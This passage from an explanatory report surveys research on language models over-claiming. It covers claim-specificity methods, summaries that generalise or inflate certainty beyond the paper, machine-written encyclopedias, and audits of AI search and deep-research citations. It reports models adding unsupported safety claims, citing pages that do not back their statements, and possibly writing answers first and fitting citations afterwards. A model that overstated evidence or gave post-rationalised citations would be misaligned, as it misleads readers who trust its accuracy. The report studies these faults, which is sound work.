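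Deletion did nearly as well as CSS, though. The published totals imply that calibrated CSS kept about 10,820 claims unchanged, almost the same number as the deletion policy, and added about 260 less specific ones. Deletion alone achieved about five-sixths of CSS's gain in utility over the unedited draft.

Even with a perfect choice for every claim, only about 250 of the 900 unsupported claims could be replaced with a less specific version that the evidence supported. The other 650 had to be removed. CSS generates only one alternative per claim, so a system that tried several might find supported versions of more claims.

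With fixed thresholds, CSS made about 2,100 claims less specific, although the evidence already fully supported most of them. Calibrating the thresholds avoided this unnecessary loss of detail. In smaller tests on HotpotQA questions, calibration raised the specificity kept from 62% to 90% for GPT-5.4 and from 72% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while precision fell by less than half a point in each case.

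The 10% limit probably had no effect on the LongFact result. Only 7.7% of the draft's claims were unsupported before any editing, so with thousands of claims to calibrate on, keeping every claim would also have passed. The researchers don't present the limit as a full statistical guarantee, since they use the same held-out claims to choose the thresholds and to test them.

### Backing off when the model is unsure

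CSS needs evidence to compare claims with. Other methods rely on the model's own uncertainty, so they can work on text written from memory.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a method called Selective Abstraction. The model splits its answer into atomic claims and states how confident it is in each. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes less and less specific versions, ending with no claim at all, and states its confidence in those too. The system picks the most specific version that passes the threshold, and the model then assembles the chosen claims into a new text.

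Instead of giving every less specific claim the same weight, Goren and colleagues estimate how much information each one contains. They count how many things of the same type the claim would fit. If $E$ is the set of all people in the database Wikidata, and $E_c$ is the set of people who fit claim $c$, the information in the claim is

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log|E_c|}{\log|E|}$$

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the less specific version keeps about 70% of the information. "Is a person" applies to everyone listed, so it scores zero. In the drug example, fewer drugs work in general than have helped 40 patients in some study, so the measure would sensibly rate "the drug works" as more informative than the claim about 40 patients.

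Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 biographies and 76 LongFact prompts. A program checked each claim against Wikipedia. They varied the threshold for treating a claim as uncertain and averaged the error rate over the range of information kept. Making uncertain claims less specific (Selective Abstraction) lowered this average by 20.7% for biographies and 13.2% for LongFact, compared with deleting them. The largest reduction was 35.6%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies.

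A simpler approach is to tell the model to match its level of detail to its certainty as it writes. When both methods kept the same amount of information, this approach had error rates 12.0 percentage points higher than Selective Abstraction on biographies and 9.6 points higher on LongFact. Asking the model to revise its whole answer did somewhat better, but still worse than working claim by claim. Selective Abstraction was only 7% to 8% better on average than letting the model rewrite individual uncertain claims freely, without an ordered series of versions, so most of its advantage seems to come from handling each claim separately.

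#### Many answers to the same question

A model's stated confidence may be inaccurate, so the method of Jiang and colleagues measures how much its answers vary. They sampled 100 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B and grouped those that matched. The system starts with the most common answer and adds similar ones until the set covers a large enough share of the 100. GPT-4o then writes a claim that fits the answers in the set and excludes the others.

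For example, if a model usually dates Brexit to 2020 but sometimes to 2019 or 2016, the system adds 2019 first because it is closer to 2020, even if the model gives 2016 more often. The result might be "in 2019 or 2020". Adding 2016 first would leave a gap that is awkward to describe.

This method comes with a statistical guarantee. The researchers use questions with known answers to find how large a share the group must cover to keep the error rate below a chosen limit, with high probability. Accuracy on new questions from SimpleQA and Natural Questions stayed within the guaranteed range. But the limits tested on SimpleQA were error rates of 55% to 95%, so even the strictest limit guaranteed only 45% accuracy.

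Jiang and colleagues also report that their small model was more accurate than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2% on SimpleQA. The comparison isn't fair, because they changed the grading so that less specific answers could count as right. But the result does show that a weak model can give many more true answers if it doesn't have to be precise.

Selective Abstraction chooses its threshold in a similar way. In 500 trial runs per benchmark, the average error rate came close to the target, though individual runs varied. Both guarantees assume that new questions resemble the ones used for calibration, so a threshold chosen on biographies may not be safe for reports on fisheries law.

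#### Training a model to judge its own claims

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to give better confidence estimates. Their method, CURE, teaches the model to list its claims with a confidence for each. The system can then delete claims below a confidence threshold, but it doesn't make them less specific. After training, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's claims that were correct rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies.

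Liu and Wang found it important to train confidence and accuracy in separate stages. When they rewarded both at once, about 95% of the model's confidence scores were above 0.9, whether or not the claims were right.

The confidence scores improved less than the claims did. On FactBench, another set of long-answer prompts, the chance that a correct claim scored higher than an incorrect one rose from 54% to 67% (random scores would give 50%). On biographies, it fell from 69% to 68%. Deleting claims that score below a threshold will therefore remove many true claims and leave many false ones.

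### Support in the evidence or confidence in the model

| Method | What happens to a doubtful claim | How the system judges it |
|---|---|---|
| CSS | One less specific version, or omission | Comparison with the evidence |
| Selective Abstraction | Several less specific versions, then omission | The model's stated confidence |
| Conformal Linguistic Calibration | A version that covers several possible answers | Agreement among 100 answers |
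| CURE | Omission | The model's stated confidence, after training on claims checked against retrieved evidence |

These two ways of judging can give opposite results for the same sentence. Suppose a model is 95% sure that the governments signed in 1987, and it is right. Selective Abstraction would probably keep the year, while CSS would remove it if the news notice were the only evidence. Removing the year takes a correct detail away from a user who wants true statements, but keeping it would be an over-claim in a report that must cite the notice.

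CSS has the opposite weakness when the source is wrong. If the notice named the wrong city, CSS would keep it, while a model with good memory might have low confidence in it. A retrieve-then-draft system that has to support every sentence needs to compare its claims with the evidence, and could use the model's confidence to choose which supported claims to check against a second source.

Checking the rewritten claim matters as much as checking the original. CSS scores the less specific version against the evidence, so a strict scorer should reject "the drug works" if the source describes only 40 patients. A method based on confidence could accept that claim, because the model may assign it high confidence.

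### Summaries that claim more than the paper

Models also leave out details without being asked to be less specific, which often makes a claim broader. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarised. The models received the source text, so a failed search can't explain the broader claims.

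The researchers counted a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of the following:

- It described a whole category without a quantifier, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It reported a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two once-weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B summarised the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omits the dose, duration and comparison, and adds a claim about safety.

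Of 100 medical abstracts, 20% already had generalised conclusions. The table gives the percentage of summaries that had them, first for a plain summary request and then for one that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

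Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the study, it raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they didn't test that explanation. The models may also have written longer summaries when asked to be accurate. One generalised conclusion was enough for a summary to count as generalised, and the analysis didn't control for length.

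In summaries of the same 100 medical articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times higher for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than for experts writing in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Those experts write for other experts, so the gap might be smaller for summaries by a university press office.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, calls the study careful but warns that it uses a very specific definition of overgeneralisation. A change of tense, for example, is a weak sign of exaggeration. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not" cause significantly more premature heartbeats, and a summary changed this to "does not". Other research might justify the present tense, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the evidence supported the broader wording. But a user who asks for a summary of one paper has only that paper as evidence,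 and the dulaglutide summary goes beyond its paper on any reasonable definition.

Ordinary fact-checking can miss overclaims because, as Abu Ahmad and colleagues point out, they are often too sweeping for a checker to select for verification.

#### Later tests

Later studies have examined related faults in newer models but have not repeated the same test. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured changes in certainty instead of scope. They asked models to rewrite 397 one-sentence scientific findings as if for a newspaper. Another model then judged which version sounded more certain.

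| | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |

Most of the models exaggerated more often than they understated, but GPT-5.4 did the reverse. This fits the finding by Liao and colleagues that the later GPT-6 Astra adds qualifications with no basis in its material.

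Newspaper style explains some of these changes, but probably not all. Human-written news reports on the same findings changed the certainty in only 23.9% of cases. The models also changed it when they paraphrased single sentences. When they paraphrased or summarised whole abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and raised it between 3 and 11 times as often as they lowered it. The figures for abstracts are less reliable, because Belem and colleagues checked their judge against people only for single sentences, not for whole documents.

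Repeated paraphrasing can make over-claiming worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% were more certain than the originals after one round and 40% were after five. This is a risk for research agents that pass findings through several summaries before writing a report.

The two studies disagree on some remedies. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting the temperature (the randomness of the model's output) to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but Belem and colleagues found that it increased changes in certainty. Prompts worked better in the later study. Combining instructions to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced changes in the newspaper task from 64.3% to 41.9%. Only the instruction about certainty removed the tendency to exaggerate more often than understate. Naming the fault in the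 prompt may work better than asking for accuracy in general, though the studies' models and measures differ too much to be sure.

To study why models write such sweeping sentences, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked people and models how best to report a statistically significant result with a medium effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, while people chose it 6% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually preferred "this study suggests", as most people did. Both models also rated unqualified claims as more credible and more widely applicable than laypeople did, while psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them lower. These are stated preferences, so they don't show how often either model drops a qualification when it summarises a paper.

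Models may exaggerate less when questions are narrow. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about papers on cancers linked to microbes, with no invented or distorted statements in 75 cases. But on questions about methods, the models often failed to consider sample size or the country of the study. Such omissions could lead a reader to think that a small local study applies everywhere, even if every sentence in the answer is accurate.

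### Can a weak system hide behind vague claims?

A system that writes only "the governments signed an agreement at some point" will rarely be wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that an untrained model asked to be less specific often replaced names with "someone" or "something". Their trained rewriter made mistakes too. At a high confidence setting, it changed a man's birth date of May 8, 1994 to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is almost useless to a reader and doesn't follow from the original date.

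The developers of CSS acknowledge that vagueness could make a weak system look trustworthy. Their answer is to report how much specificity survives alongside the share of supported claims. Utility combines the two, but it doesn't fully prevent the problem. If a share $p$ of a draft's claims is supported, leaving the draft alone scores $2p - 1$. Making every claim vague enough to be supported scores 0.6. The vague text therefore wins whenever

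$$2p - 1 < 0.6, \qquad \text{so } p < 0.8$$

This treatment would hurt a good draft like GPT-5.4's but help a poor one. CSS also gives "in the 1980s" and "at some point in history" the same score, 0.6. The information measure used by Goren and colleagues would score them differently, but it requires a database that can count the cases that fit each claim.

Retained specificity has another limitation as a way to compare systems, because it measures each text against its own draft. A model that writes vaguely from the start can keep 100% of its specificity. For a fair comparison, both systems would answer the same questions, and researchers would report the number and precision of supported facts in each answer.

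## Evidence at scale: machine-written encyclopedias and AI search products

Most of the experiments so far used questions that researchers had picked in advance. Evidence on a much larger scale comes from an encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles that language models wrote from memory, and from AI search, especially Google's AI Overviews. These are generated answers, with links, that appear above Google's ordinary results.

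### An encyclopedia written from memory

LLMpedia, by Saeed and Razniewski, is an encyclopedia written by language models. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 120,000 each. Each model started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote articles on the subjects it had linked to, and kept following links from each new set of articles. The models therefore chose most of the subjects themselves, including many that no benchmark would cover.

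Checking every article would have been too expensive, so the audit covers a sample of 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects, according to a companion paper by Saeed and Razniewski. A program took up to ten claims from each article and searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article's own claims couldn't influence the search. The evidence was either the subject's Wikipedia article or up to three pages from a curated list of 133 web domains. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, then labelled each claim.

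| GPT-5-mini's articles | Subjects with evidence | Supported | Unverifiable | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, checked against Wikipedia | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 30.5% | 1.2% |
| Same sample, checked against the web domains | 779 of 1,000 | 56.5% | 42.8% | 0.7% |
| Subjects not in Wikipedia, checked against the web domains | 311 of 433 | 57.6% | 41.8% | 0.6% |

These percentages leave out subjects for which the program found no evidence. If claims about the 122 omitted subjects in the last row counted as unsupported, the supported share would fall from 57.6% to about 41%. Some of those subjects may not exist, since a model can invent a subject, link to it and then write an article about it.

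The refuted share is very low, and Saeed and Razniewski conclude that GPT-5-mini doesn't make more false claims about obscure subjects, only more unverifiable ones. I don't think the data establish this. In their companion paper, they are more careful and allow that an unverifiable claim could be either real knowledge or a plausible invention. Some are certainly real knowledge. In the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and neither supported nor refuted the other six, though web pages then supported five of those six. But models should make the most errors on facts that appear rarely in their training data, and a short Wikipedia article is likely to omit those same facts. The refuted share could therefore be low even if the model makes many errors that nobody can detect.

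For over-claiming, the distinction matters less, because either way the evidence didn't support almost a third of the claims about subjects in Wikipedia.

### Why a smaller test gave 89.5%

Before the main run, Saeed and Razniewski tested several prompts on GPT-5-mini. The prompt they later used for the whole encyclopedia produced a sample of 500 articles in which Wikipedia supported 89.5% of the claims. That was 21 percentage points more than in the random sample from the main run.

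The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the most likely reason is that the trial articles were closer to the starting point. In the million-article main run, the supported share was 94.0% for subjects one link away from Vannevar Bush, 80.3% at three links and 56.0% at six. About 96% of subjects in that run were at least four links away, leaving more than 40,000 within three links. The trial drew its 500 articles from a run of only 5,000. If that run grew in the same way, it would have stopped well before reaching the obscure subjects that make up most of the encyclopedia.

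Distance can't fully explain the difference, though, because the evidence refuted 4.5% of the claims in the trial but no more than 2.0% at any distance in the main run.

The comparison between prompts is more informative than the level:

| GPT-5-mini, 500 articles per version | Supported | Unverifiable | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 89.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Confidence stated for each link | 89.7% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
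| Fact sheet written first | 93.0% | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| Fact sheet and confidence | 93.7% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Standard prompt, more reasoning | 84.6% | 7.3% | 8.2% |

The confidence prompt changed almost nothing. It required the model to attach a score to each subject it linked to, and the program discarded links that scored below 0.75. The scores rated links, not claims, so this was a poor test of whether stating confidence reduces over-claiming.

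The fact sheet worked better. Before writing, the model listed facts about the subject that it was at least 0.75 confident in, which cut the share of unverifiable claims by almost half. This also raised the cost by about a third, so Saeed and Razniewski left it out of the main run. More reasoning nearly doubled the share of refuted claims, and they suspect that GPT-5-mini used the extra reasoning to add speculative detail. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning reduced GPT-5.2's failures on legal questions.

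### How far to trust the checker

A human expert reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 87.9% of the "supported" verdicts, 81.8% of the "refuted" ones and 93.9% of the "insufficient" ones. Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements largely cancel out. That is roughly true in a sample with equal numbers of each verdict, but in the random sample of articles "supported" was more than twice as common as "insufficient". If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates there, and every wrong verdict of the other two kinds should have been "supported", the supported share becomes

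$$0.684 \times 0.879 + 0.305 \times 0.061 + 0.012 \times 0.182 \approx 0.62$$

On these assumptions, the true figure is at most about 62%, not 68.4%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only 33 verdicts of each kind.

The review's published results also contain contradictions. The expert reportedly agreed with 27 of the 33 "refuted" verdicts but classified only 24 claims as refuted overall. In a second review of 30 verdicts based on web pages, the reported agreement on the ten "supported" verdicts is 93.3%, but agreement on ten verdicts must be a multiple of 10%. The judge seems accurate enough to show that unverifiable claims greatly outnumber refuted ones, but not to measure the rate of either to within a few percentage points.

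### LLMpedia against Grokipedia

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), the company's model Grok writes and revises the articles and assembles their citations. Early versions included articles copied or adapted from Wikipedia, while later ones rely on its text less directly. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that the first release had much longer articles and many more citations than Wikipedia, but that the citations varied widely in quality and some were to conversations with the Grok chatbot.

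Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write articles from memory on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most edited topics and compared them with Grokipedia's articles as of February 2026.

| | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by Wikipedia | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| Unverifiable from Wikipedia | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| Refuted by Wikipedia | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Supported by the web domains | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia's wording (0 to 1) | 0.256 | 0.493 |
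| Average length in words | 2,016 | 7,376 |

Text written from memory scored higher on both kinds of evidence, even though Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's. This comparison can't establish that writing from memory is better than retrieving sources first, because the two encyclopedias use different models and xAI hasn't disclosed how Grokipedia works. Nobody outside the company knows which sources, if any, Grok reads before it writes a given article.

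Length probably accounts for part of the gap. Grokipedia's articles are longer on average than the Wikipedia articles they were compared with (about 4,100 words), so they are bound to contain details that Wikipedia lacks. Against the web domains, which have broader coverage, LLMpedia's lead shrank from 6.9 points to 2.9. That is only about two standard errors, given how much the scores vary between articles.

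The topics also suit a model writing from memory. Wikipedia supported 86.0% of GPT-5-mini's claims on these topics, compared with 68.4% in the random sample. Grokipedia had more than twice LLMpedia's share of refuted claims, which shows that staying close to a good source's wording does not guarantee accuracy. The ranking could easily be different on an obscure topic, such as a minor fisheries agreement.

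### More accurate answers with weaker support

Google's AI Overviews use retrieval, and auditors usually check whether the cited pages support the text. The AI startup Oumi conducted the best-known audit at the request of *The New York Times*. According to The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA questions in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%.

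Support for the answers seemed to get worse. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully back rose from 37% to 56%. The primary account, by Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, gives these numbers a different meaning. They are shares of all overviews, correct or not, and come from only 158 questions for which Oumi got usable overviews in both rounds:

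| 158 matched questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

As a share of correct answers, the figure also rose, from about 42% to 60%. A change this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 158 questions. In the larger set of 1,609 usable overviews from Gemini 3, 57% of the correct ones contained at least one unsupported claim.

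An overview can answer correctly and still add an unsupported detail, because accuracy here refers only to the question asked, while support covers every claim in the overview. Gemini 3 might also answer more questions from its training and cite pages that fit the answers only loosely, which would be post-rationalised citation. Or its overviews might contain more claims, any of which could be unsupported. Oumi's figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

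Google objected that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. The errors could account for a good part of the 9% of answers that Oumi counted as incorrect, since an estimated 3% of SimpleQA's own answers are wrong. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on Google's corrected version. Errors in the benchmark can't explain the missing support, however, because the test of support doesn't use the benchmark's answers. Google's second point is fair. OpenAI kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so ordinary searches are probably easier.

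A bigger weakness is that Webb compared the claims only with the linked passages, not the whole pages. Webb kept only overviews whose links all pointed to specific passages. The rest of a page may support a claim that the linked passage doesn't, as Zhang and colleagues found with short quotes, and Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have used text outside the passages. Webb checked the claims with Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, and describes a manual check of only 25 accurate overviews.

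Some individual errors are harder to dispute. The Decoder describes an overview that gave the Bob Marley Museum's opening year as 1987 instead of 1986. Its sources were a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. In another case, Google found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but the overview stated that there was no record of his induction.

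### Two larger audits of AI Overviews

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending queries to Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. They then used Grok 4.1 Fast to compare 98,020 claims with the full text of the cited pages.

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim | 84.6% |
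| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three rows give the headline figure of 11.0% unsupported claims. This is a share of claims, although some reports describe it as a share of results. Xu and colleagues count vague claims as consistent with the source, although these are over-claims too. One of their examples is an overview stating that the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m., a time that a cited page gave for the 2025 ceremony. Including vague claims raises the total to 15.4%.

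Other choices push the figure up. The researchers couldn't read cited videos or social media posts. If those supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, only about 5.3% of claims would remain unsupported. Pages cited for weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the program read them. Two annotators reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts and overturned two, both for being too generous.

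Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a much worse result in September. They submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and found that the cited pages supported only 47.1% of the statements they could check. Their checker, an earlier version of Oumi's model, was stricter than human coders. After correcting for this, they estimate 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

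| | Questions | Evidence | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | Difficult trivia | Cited passages | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Cited pages | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Long health questions | Cited pages | 47%, or 57% after correction |

Health as a subject doesn't explain the gap. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, health had the highest support of any category, 94.8%, though this came from only 74 overviews. A short trending query may need one fact from a page, while a HealthBench question averages 44 words and often describes a person's circumstances, so the answer has to apply general advice to a case that no page discusses. The checkers also differ, but a stricter checker can't be the only reason for the low figure, because the human coders working with Agnoli and colleagues judged only 67% of a sample of 100 statements supported.

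The share of overviews with no unsupported claims is similar in the first two audits. Xu and colleagues found that 42% were fully supported, and Webb counted 39% as both correct and fully supported. Overviews of trending topics contained about 13 claims each, compared with three for the trivia questions, so they had many more chances to include an unsupported one. A headline about "half of overviews" and one about "11% of claims" can therefore describe products of similar quality.

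#### Do the citations affect accuracy?

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for missing content. But among the 2,065 overviews for which doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% contained such a claim.

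Overviews that were better supported by their citations were no more accurate (rank correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations scored about the same on accuracy and completeness as those with them (40.4% and 39.2%). Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely more on its weights than on the retrieved pages, or may write the answer first and then look for matching citations. Noise in both automatic measures could also hide a weak relationship, and a faithful summary of a poor page would still score poorly by a doctor's standards. Agnoli and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing these explanations would require answers from the same model without retrieval.

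### Audits of deep-research reports

Research agents read more pages than an AI Overview does and write much longer texts. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited reports and checked each citation in three ways: whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts. These are the results for some of the models:

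| | Link works | Right topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

As in HalluHard, most of the failures were citations to real pages that didn't support the claim. A reader who clicks a few links and finds relevant pages will think the citations are much more reliable than they are.

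More searching seemed to make the reports worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute this to information overload.

Part of the drop may come from the scoring. The program checks each sentence against each of its cited sources separately. Suppose a sentence takes the city of a signing from one page and the year from another, and cites both. Both checks could fail because neither page supports the whole sentence, even though the two together do. An agent that reads more pages will probably write more sentences like this. The program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it wasn't meant to support. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing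 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they don't report how often people agreed with it.

Older systems sometimes cite links that don't work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, counted a web address as invented if it didn't work and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of it. By this test, two deep-research agents invented 10.7% of the addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search, mostly from 2024 and 2025.

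The averages combine two agents with very different rates. Google's, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented 13.3% of its addresses, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, less than most of the models with ordinary search. Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search invented 4.8%. It gave about 16 addresses per question and Google's agent gave 113, so the number of invented addresses rose from fewer than one per answer to about 15 per report.

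Dead links are easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links fell below 1% for each model (from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1). But the tool, like a catalogue check, doesn't detect when a real page fails to support the claim.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10% to 20% of claims in investment reports by research agents could not be verified from their citations. In one example it describes, a report stated that the British competition authority had closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the official case page it cited gives the date as 3 November. Another report correctly described Synopsys's $35 billion acquisition of Ansys but cited a page that had never existed.

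An unsupported detail can also enter a report before the writing starts. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines systems in which one agent plans the report, others research parts of it and another writes it. The writing agent can draw on the plan, which usually has no citations, as well as the researchers' notes, which usually do. If the planning agent adds a year such as 1987 to the plan from memory, the writing agent may treat it as a research finding and place it next to a citation for something else.

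### The missing comparison with memory

None of these audits of search products and research agents includes the same model writing without sources, so they can't show whether retrieval reduced over-claiming. Comparing their rates with LLMpedia's doesn't fill the gap, because Saeed and Razniewski looked for independent evidence on each subject, while the audits of AI Overviews checked claims against the pages the product had cited.

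The choice of questions affects the results too. Half of the trending queries that Xu and colleagues submitted were about sports, and SimpleQA is weighted towards facts that models get wrong, so neither sample shows how often a typical user sees unsupported claims.

An early test of AI search tools has the same limitation. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools rarely declined when they couldn't answer accurately, and that paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones. The sources were easy to find, since the researchers had chosen excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results, although some of the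 publishers blocked the tools' crawlers. Search didn't stop these products from guessing, but the test didn't measure how often they would have guessed without it.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and to GPT-4 without retrieval, and reviewed the answers by hand. The vendors had advertised their tools as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations, but the tools gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support them, for between 17% and 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4. The tools also differed from GPT-4 in ways other than retrieval, so the gap can't be attributed to retrieval alone.
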